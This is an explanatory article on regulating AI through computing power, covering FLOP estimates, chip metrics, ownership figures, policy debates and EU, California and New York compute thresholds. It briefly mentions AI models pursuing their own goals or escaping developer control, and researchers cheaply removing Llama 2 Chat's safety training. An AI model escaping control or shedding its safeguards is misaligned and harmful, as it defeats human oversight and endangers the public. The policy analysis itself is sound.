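# Regulating access to computing power for AI, and staffing and funding the bodies that do it

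## What computing power is, how it is measured and who supplies it

Computing power, or "compute", here means the chips and chip-time that developers use to train and run AI models. The chips are specialised processors in large data centres. Governments have begun to regulate AI through this hardware, an approach called compute regulation. They attach legal duties to large training runs, license the sale and rental of chips, and try to check where chips are and what they are used for. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Regulators took an interest in chips largely because they are physical goods that somebody has to make, ship and supply with electricity, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

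### Training and inference

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds the model text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for trillions of tokens. Inference means running the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the model answers a user's question one token at a time.

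Training and inference make different demands on hardware. A large training run uses thousands of chips, working as one machine, for weeks or months. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and a company can spread it over many sites because one user's question does not depend on another's.

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, estimates how much compute exists and who has it. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training. Within the research and training share, experiments used more compute than final training runs, at least in 2024. The training run behind a released model therefore accounts for only a minority of its developer's chip-time, though most legal thresholds refer to the compute used in that run.

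### Counting operations

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP counts a total, like kilometres driven. FLOP/s is a speed, like kilometres per hour. A chip has a speed in FLOP/s and a training run has a total in FLOP, and speed multiplied by time gives the total. (Many texts write "FLOPS" for both, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

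For a language model, a simple rule estimates the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. When the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by one number and adds the result to a running sum. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* follows the usual convention and counts this multiplication and addition as two FLOP. The training program then works backward from the error. It calculates how the error depends on the parameter, so that it can adjust the parameter. It also calculates how the error depends on the number that the parameter multiplied, so that it can carry the calculation back to the previous layer of the model. Each of these calculations takes another multiplication and addition, which adds four operations and brings the total to six.

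Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, makes a convenient example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Converting this into chip-time requires the speed of a chip. Nvidia's H100, a processor the US company introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. No chip sustains its peak during training, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 40% of peak, a reasonable figure for a large run, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The run then takes about 9.6 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 27 million chip-hours, which is about 70 days on 16,000 chips.

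The same calculation works in reverse, so someone who knows how many chips a developer used, of what type and for how long, can estimate the training compute without knowing anything about the model. Our World in Data's figures, which come from Epoch AI's database, rest partly on such hardware estimates where a developer has published no total. The two methods can be used to check each other, but both have weaknesses. The hardware method depends on a guess about what percentage of their peak speed the chips reached. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. It should also count only the parameters a model activates for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total.

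Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A model has therefore used as much compute for inference as for training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens.

Llama's total is no longer near the top. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the training compute of notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Its highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, some 25 times the Llama figure. About half of the 1,102 notable models in the database have no estimate, and many of those are among the newest leading models, whose training runs regulators care about most.

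### Rating a chip

A chip performs more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. The H100 manages about 989 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so a bare speed means little unless the length of the numbers comes with it. US export rules deal with this through a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation:

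TPP of an H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 8-bit figures give the same answer (1,979 × 8). A seller therefore gains nothing by quoting one format over another.

Researchers who add up chips from different manufacturers tend to use the H100-equivalent instead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. H100-equivalents and TPP rank most chips almost identically, and multiplying H100-equivalents by 15,800 gives a fair approximation of TPP. The table applies this conversion to six chips and takes their speeds, power ratings and prices from Epoch AI's sales data.

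| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents | Approximate TPP | Rated power | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia, for China | 0.15 | 2,400 | 400 W | $12,000 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 5,000 | 400 W | $12,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 12,000 | 700 W | $20,000 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 | 15,800 | 700 W | $25,000 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 | 37,000 | 960 W | $12,000 (Google's own cost) |
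| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 | 40,000 | 1,200 W | $37,000 |

The number of chips alone is therefore a poor measure of computing power, because a thousand B200s can, on paper, do the work of nearly seventeen thousand H20s. The H100 is now used mainly as a unit for measuring computing power. Nvidia sold about 790,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 and about 127,000 a year later, when it was mostly selling the newer B200 and B300.

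The gap between a chip's rated and actual speed matters most for inference. To produce each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and the speed of that memory, or of the links between chips, often limits output and leaves the arithmetic units idle. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, built an index that takes memory and communication into account. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. TPP and FLOP/s describe training hardware fairly well but can seriously understate improvements in inference.

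### Clusters and data centres

Llama's parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, take up about 810 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill more than ten chips. Developers split the model and the training text over many chips. Typically, eight H100s share a server with very fast links between them, a few servers fill a rack, and a network joins the racks into a cluster. A cluster is any amount of compute that works as a single system. The chips exchange results at every step of training and cannot get far ahead of one another. Distance and slow connections make this exchange less efficient, so developers usually keep a cluster in one large data centre, as Sastry and colleagues note.

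The 16,000 chips in the Llama example would cost about $400 million at the table's price, excluding servers and buildings. Their rated power totals 11 megawatts. The site would need roughly double that, by the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, because servers, networking and cooling also draw power.

By current standards this is a small installation. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site that Amazon runs in New Carlisle for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reached 300,000 in June 2025. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed Colossus 2, also in Tennessee, as the largest. One of Huawei's main data centres in China, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia,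 had an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

### From lithography machine to cloud

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 positions that a country might occupy. Several of the positions that matter most for AI chips are each occupied by one or two countries.

Lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use it. ASML's customer TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all the chips behind frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The main exception is Huawei's Ascend chips, which SMIC makes in China.

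Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor, and a step called advanced packaging joins the two on a common base. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a commercial briefing, says that SK Hynix of South Korea supplies most of the memory for Nvidia's chips, followed by Samsung and Micron. It also reports a chronic shortage. Epoch AI estimated that producing the chips of four large designers cost about $53 billion in 2025, including memory and packaging.

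The designers own no such factories. The largest, Nvidia, supplies over 60% of total AI computing power, and much of the rest comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Google's share may be rising. Broadcom, its partner in producing TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they have as much computing power as 2 million H100s, double that of the previous quarter's shipments.

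Nvidia often delivers chips to firms that assemble servers, so the first buyer on record may never run them. The finished servers go mostly to a few very large technology companies, known as hyperscalers, and to smaller specialists such as CoreWeave. Many of these owners are cloud providers, which rent out the chips by the hour over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest clouds. Buying is also concentrated. Epoch AI infers from Nvidia's disclosures that the company's top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue.

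A government that hosts one of these steps does not necessarily control it. Liu and Turobov distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four.

### How many chips there are, and who has them

By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Cumulative sales roughly tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected them to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring them to between 40 and 60 million by the end of the year. Growth has slowed since 2023, when the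 computing power of newly sold chips rose about sixfold. Epoch AI calculates that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

These estimates come from financial reports, analysts and the press. Most could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and those for Amazon's chips are the least reliable. There is no public register to check them against.

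Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone owned about a quarter. These shares don't show how much compute each AI developer can use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they run on, and Google and Meta devote much of their hardware to advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers had the following amounts of compute available in December 2025.

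| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | Parent company, with some rental |
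| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million | Mostly its own |

OpenAI could have repeated the Llama training run in about 15 hours with its whole fleet running at the same 40% of peak. Even so, the five leading developers together probably had less than half of the compute then in operation. Smaller developers, users of openly available models and non-language applications had the rest. A rule that binds the five hyperscalers therefore covers far more chips than one that binds the five leading developers. The division between the two groups also changes quickly. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, a direct competitor, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

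According to Epoch AI's customs-based figures, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Chinese companies can also rent capacity abroad, so a chip's location does not determine who uses it. Smuggled chips add further uncertainty, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its ownership estimates for China.

### Four public bodies

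Four agencies do most of the regulating and testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls. It decides which chips need a licence, grants or refuses licences, and penalises companies that ship without one. The AI Office, inside the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers and evaluate their models, and the Commission can fine developers that don't comply. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, but it has no regulatory powers and relies on developers' cooperation. Its US counterpart, formerly the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI, took its present name in 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page,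 the center's job is to test models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements with developers, and also to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

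## Deciding whether to regulate compute at all

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest version of the case for regulating AI through its hardware. Their argument has four steps:

1. The most capable AI models need a great deal of compute.
2. Compute in large amounts is easy to detect, to withhold and to measure, and few companies supply it.
3. Data, algorithms and skilled people lack most of these properties.
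4. A state that wants to influence AI through its inputs should therefore act on compute.

The conclusion is that compute is the most practical input to regulate, which leaves open whether a government should regulate any input. The paper's 19 authors disagree about which of the policies they describe, if any, are desirable. Three of them, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, write in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that "some things are better ungoverned".

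### Whether capable AI needs much compute

The evidence for the first step comes mainly from scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in training compute lowers it by roughly the same percentage, provided that the model and the amount of text grow too. Scaling laws are less reliable for individual skills, which can appear suddenly as compute increases. Some researchers attribute part of the suddenness to tests that give no credit for answers that are nearly right.

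According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have taken more than 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithms, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a leading model needs only a modest cluster, inspectors could miss it. Another user replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

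Even so, 10^26 FLOP would keep about 32,000 H100s busy for three months at 40% of peak speed, and those chips would cost some $800 million. Yet Anthropic could have done that much computation in about two and a half days with all the compute it had in December 2025. The first step of the argument therefore holds better for developers than for individual models. Staying at the frontier takes enormous compute, because it includes running experiments and serving customers, but training one frontier model may take much less once somebody has worked out how.

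### Whether a state can detect, withhold and measure it

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on four properties. The ratings are their own judgments.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
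| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because a large cluster needs a building, a cooling system and a great deal of electricity. Satellite images can reveal most such sites, although an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. It is harder to tell which sites do AI work, because many data centres do none and an image of the roof does not show what the chips are computing, so a government has to get that information from the operator.

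Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one customer's work is also unavailable to other customers. A published algorithm can't be controlled this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. But denying access to chips only prevents future computation. Once a model exists, its weights are a file that a thief or the developer can spread as easily as any other.

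Quantifiability is perhaps the best established of the four properties. Officials can count chips, and manufacturers publish how fast each chip runs. These figures measure capacity but don't show what the chips are used for. Even the instructions a chip receives are so elementary that they barely show what program they belong to.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the concentration of the AI chip and nuclear supply chains. Each of the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. This gives leverage to the few governments with authority over those companies. Other governments can regulate data centres on their own soil, but they cannot cut off anyone's supply of chips. Cutting off supply also weakens this leverage, because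 customers who lose access to chips have a strong reason to build their own supply chain.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that existing policies tend to assume, without demonstrating, that hardware controls are technically feasible. Even if compute can be controlled in principle, regulating it still requires working instruments and people to operate them.

### Why not regulate use instead?

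Most product regulation covers the sale and use of finished goods, and governments could regulate AI the same way. Sastry and colleagues expect governments to do so, but argue that such rules would not be enough for the most severe risks, for two reasons. First, a single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so nobody can reliably find every copy, especially those that criminals or hostile states have stolen. Second, the damage may not depend on how widely a model is used. One user who gets a pathogen design can pass it on to thousands of people, and a model that pursues its own goals could do harm before the developer releases it.

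Both reasons support intervening before or during training, but only for models dangerous enough to justify it. Nobody knows for certain beforehand which models those will be.

### Three uses of compute

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three ways a government can use compute to govern AI: to see who is developing which systems, to change who gets compute, and to enforce rules.

They call the first of these visibility. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes a current proposal for providing it. AI companies would regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. The scheme could reveal early on that a company was putting most of its chips into having AI systems build better AI systems, which might otherwise surprise everyone outside the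 company. It depends on complete coverage because, as Lifland points out, a company can get around almost any limit on research by doing the prohibited work on unmonitored chips.

Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Such voluntary disclosure is useful, but a government learns nothing from it about the companies that decline. Visibility into AI development can also calm relations between states. During the Cold War, exaggerated American estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure for a larger US missile programme, and Sastry and colleagues fear that unexplained data centres could have a similar effect.

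The second use of compute policy is allocation, which means steering compute towards some projects or countries and away from others. Export controls do this by denying access to chips, and public computing schemes do it by providing access. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of compute that AI companies spend on making models more capable. In its example, a company reduces that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. The shares for safeguards and other research more than double. The company keeps its chips and can earn more from them.

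Larsen and Dean are worried about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can make them safe. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay it by a year, which they say would most likely not be enough. The estimate depends on assumptions about how much research slows when it has fewer chips, and Anthropic's low training figures suggest that better methods can replace a good deal of hardware. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) wants governments to go much further and stop AI development altogether by targeting the chips.

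The third use is enforcement. A regulator could require a cloud provider to see the results of an independent safety audit before renting out enough chips for a large deployment. If the developer later broke the rules, the provider could cut off access within minutes, whereas a court might take years to impose a fine. This could stop a reckless company from releasing an untested model to millions of people. Sastry and colleagues would have the regulator decide who qualifies, because cloud providers make money by approving customers. Belfield suggests a similar condition on buying chips, so that companies that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

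A more exotic proposal is for chips to start a very large training run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic keys, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms highly speculative.

### Harms out of reach

All of these instruments work on large quantities of compute, so they miss harms that require little. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A hundred H100s could perform that many in about a month. If a model designed to help make pathogens used that much compute, its chip-hours would not distinguish it from thousands of harmless scientific projects, and a limit low enough to cover it would also cover them.

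Openly released models are another gap in compute regulation. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and change how the model behaves. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, with a single processor and $200. The modified model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. Rules on compute might have affected Meta's decision to train or release the model, but they could not have prevented this modification after its release.

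Ordinary misuse of a commercial chatbot is just as hard to prevent by regulating compute. A fraudster's questions use a negligible share of the service's compute, and only the company running the service can see them. Compute rules also do little about discriminatory hiring software or a flood of fake images, since these harms depend on how people use AI that is already cheap.

### How well compute stands in for danger

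Critics also object more generally that training compute is a poor measure of capability and a worse measure of harm. The Claude figures support them, as does AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an AI agent needs to complete it, so a tester who sets a fixed token limit can underestimate the model. A model's capability therefore depends partly on how much compute its user is willing to use, which the training total does not include.

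Belfield replies that better measures often come too late. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, by which time someone may have stolen it, but they can estimate training compute before they start. Regulating by compute also spares small companies, which could not afford a frontier run anyway. On this view, regulators would use compute as a first filter to choose whose models to examine more closely, then use tests of the models themselves to decide what to do next.

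The alternatives to compute also have weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, which is closer to capability than compute is. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Compute at least counts both stages. These weaknesses are a good argument for using compute in a rule that triggers tests or reports, where a mistake means some extra paperwork, but a much weaker one for using it in a rule that forbids a training run outright.

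### Power, secrecy and ordinary users

A state that decides who gets compute holds power over companies, universities and other countries. Sastry and colleagues discuss an extreme case, a public "compute reserve" that would buy most of the world's advanced chips at market prices. The reserve would release more or fewer chips at regular reviews, perhaps every six months, to adjust the pace of AI progress. They acknowledge that societies rarely entrust officials with so much control over a technical field. Large companies might also capture the regulator and turn its rules against smaller rivals.

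*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that compute is attractive to regulate because it is easy to meter and deny, but that a few owners will tend to monopolise it for the same reason, whether or not the state gets involved. Defenders of regulation can answer that private concentration is already severe, with five US companies owning 71% of AI compute. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, recommends the remedies that the United States once applied to railways, which at one time carried 90% of its coal. Cloud providers would have to serve all customers on equal terms and make their systems work with those of competitors. If that failed, the government could separate their businesses.

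Such rules could restrain the companies but would not restrain a government that had acquired the same power, so the objection still largely applies to discretionary licensing. It applies much less to a duty to report, which gives officials information but no veto.

Collecting information about compute use creates risks. Developers keep their training compute secret, sometimes from most of their own staff, because competitors could learn from it how much compute a given level of capability requires. A regulator that collected these figures from every company would be a target for spies, and an official who left for a competitor would take valuable knowledge with them. Customers of cloud providers also have reason to fear that monitoring will expose their data.

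The usual reply to privacy objections is that regulators can learn a good deal from records that cloud providers already keep for billing, such as the number and type of chips and the hours of use, which do not reveal the content of the work. In early 2024, renting enough computing power for 10^26 FLOP cost at least $100 million, so a rule that applied only above that threshold would not affect private individuals. Future chips might report only whether a job complied with the rules, though doing this reliably is still a research project. Nuclear inspectors already use similar devices, which confirm facts about a warhead while hiding its design.

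Hospitals, banks and physics departments use the same chips as AI developers, so burdens on access could slow research and business that have nothing to do with dangerous models. Sastry and colleagues respond that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. But sales have multiplied since then, and a small share doesn't help a laboratory that needs those chips. A better answer is to regulate by scale, because few scientific projects use tens of thousands of chips at once, and those that do can explain why they need them.

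### Restriction or resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study AI policy, think governments should focus on improving society's ability to cope with harm from any source, rather than on limiting the number of people with powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call the first approach resilience and the second nonproliferation. They count export controls on chips as nonproliferation.

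They argue that restriction is hard to sustain because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so monitoring has to become more intrusive every year to achieve the same result. They also argue that restriction creates single points of failure. If only a few companies may build advanced models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones and share their flaws, much as computers running Microsoft Windows shared the flaws that let worms spread in the 2000s. And if a restricted model leaks, a society that relied on the restriction has no other defence.

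In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and they see no equivalent physical bottleneck in AI. Openly available models trail the best by a few months, so a government can gain only that much time by controlling chips. To gain more time, it would have to restrict open models and perhaps the movement of researchers. They would rather have DNA synthesis companies screen their orders, and have experts use AI to find security holes in hospitals and power grids before attackers do.

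Sastry and colleagues think chips resemble uranium in that both are physical, scarce and possible to track, and inspectors have monitored nuclear material for decades. But they recognise that the comparison has a limit, because someone who knows how a bomb works still has to build one, while someone who copies a model's weights has the model without needing the compute used to train it.

The two sides partly agree. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls mostly delay the spread of a capability and rarely prevent it. They want society to use the delay to build defences, partly by giving defenders more compute. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing models before release can give defenders useful time, and they support transparency requirements and incident reporting. They therefore have little objection to visibility, and mainly oppose the attempt to keep people from obtaining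 capable models.

The main disagreement is over how much a few months would help. That may be long enough to fix known faults in widely used software, but probably not to secure every small hospital. The benefit also depends on the danger. Screening DNA orders helps against terrorists whether or not they use AI, but it is only a partial defence against a model that escapes its developer's control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the risk of such an escape speculative. They admit that some of their preferred policies, such as encouraging open releases, could make things worse if they are wrong, and advise governments to be ready to change course.

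### Safeguards that the proponents propose

Sastry and colleagues list five limits on compute regulation:

- Leave out small-scale computing, consumer devices and chips that are not for AI.
- Protect privacy, for instance by collecting as little information as possible and restricting access to it.
- Control compute in advance only where penalties after the fact would be inadequate, as with a catastrophe so large that nobody could pay for the damage.
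- Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, and loosen them where they have become too strict.
- Write protections into law, including limits on what regulators may demand, public consultation, protection for whistleblowers and a right to challenge decisions in court.

These limits meet many of the objections, but they have drawbacks. Excluding small-scale computing protects ordinary users, but as training becomes cheaper, more dangerous work will fall within the exclusion. Sastry and colleagues accept this and say that other defences will have to take over. Annual review may be too slow, because the training compute of notable models grows about fourfold a year. Court challenges also take time, which is a problem when a control is meant to gain a few months.

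### Questions for a policymaker

A government considering compute regulation for a particular aim can work through six questions.

1. How much compute does the harm require, and at what stage? If a hundred chips are enough, or the weights are already public, the government should look to other measures, such as screening DNA orders.
2. Would action after the event come too late? Fines and lawsuits can deal with most fraud and discrimination. They cannot undo a pandemic.
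3. Does the government have authority over the chips, their suppliers or the companies that use them? If not, it will need allies, or rules on the models that companies sell in its market.
4. Would information be enough? A duty to report costs less and is easier to reverse than a power to refuse chips, and it can show whether stronger measures are necessary.
5. How much time will the control gain, and who will do what with it? A one-year delay is of little use if nobody has the money or the staff to prepare for what comes next.
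6. Who else will bear the cost, and how can they object? If a university has to wait six months for an export licence and cannot appeal, the government has probably drawn the rule too widely.

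## Setting a compute threshold for developers' duties

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. Its drafters must decide which computation counts, where to set the threshold, what the duties are, who reports and who may change the threshold later. The European Union, California and New York have made these choices in law. President Biden made them for the United States in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

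| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish basic facts about the model and report safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
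| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Much as in California, with faster incident reports and a disclosure statement from large developers | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Report training runs, security measures and test results to the federal government | Revoked |

The EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that models already on the EU market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

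Congress has been slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. At least two federal drafts would use a compute threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act largely follows the state laws' definition of a frontier model, but adds a revenue test for all frontier developers and penalties of up to $1 million a day. The other draft would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The investor David Sacks, who says that Anthropic wrote that draft, objects that it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

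### What counts towards the total

The most detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, a developer counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which goes well beyond the main training run:

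- Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count.
- So does generating synthetic data, meaning training text that another model writes, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count all 100.
- If the developer starts from the weights of an existing model, or merges several models, the compute that went into those weights counts too.

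When developers count compute toward the threshold, they can leave out safety tests, other diagnostic work, and experiments whose only benefit was what the researchers learned, including many failed runs. This excludes a lot of compute, since OpenAI uses more on experiments than on final training runs. But if these experiments were counted, it would be hard to say which finished model each one belonged to.

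The exclusion for distillation is more troubling. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the exclusion lets the developer leave out the compute that trained the large model. A company could train a very large model, keep it off the market and sell a much cheaper imitation with similar abilities, whose counted compute might be far below the threshold. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, but the version that takes effect in January does not.

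The California and New York laws count the compute used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Neither law mentions synthetic data or failed runs, so developers have to judge for themselves whether to count them.

The EU guidelines, unlike TPP, count every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers, so a developer that switches to shorter numbers can finish sooner but does not reduce its total. The developer may calculate the total from its chips and their hours of use, or from the size of the model and its training data, if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

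### One model under each law

Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and somebody then trains it further with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

In the EU, if the same company does both stages, its model passes the threshold. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass it. That may be before training starts, because developers reserve chips in advance and the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run. If the company had first planned a smaller second stage, it would have had to keep a running total and notify the Commission once the plan changed. With an error of 30%, the true figure could be between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, but the company has to act on its best estimate.

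If a second company does the further training, the Commission regards it as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is about 2.7 × 10^24, and the further training takes 3 × 10^24, so the second company becomes the provider. The guidelines do not discuss whether a model made this way passes 10^25, but they do require a developer to count the compute behind weights that it reuses. The total is again 1.1 × 10^25, so the second company very probably has to notify. It would still be the provider if it could neither find out nor estimate the original figure, because the limit for modifying a base model of this class would then be fixed at about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, far less than the further training takes.

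Under the two EU tests, a model can exceed the compute threshold without either company having to notify the Commission. If the second company had used 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the finished model would have taken 1.04 × 10^25, but the modification would have used only 30% as much compute as the original. The second company would therefore not normally count as a provider, and the first company's own model would still be at 8 × 10^24. The Commission could reply that the one-third test is only indicative and that the modification had significantly changed the model, but it would first have to find out about the modification.

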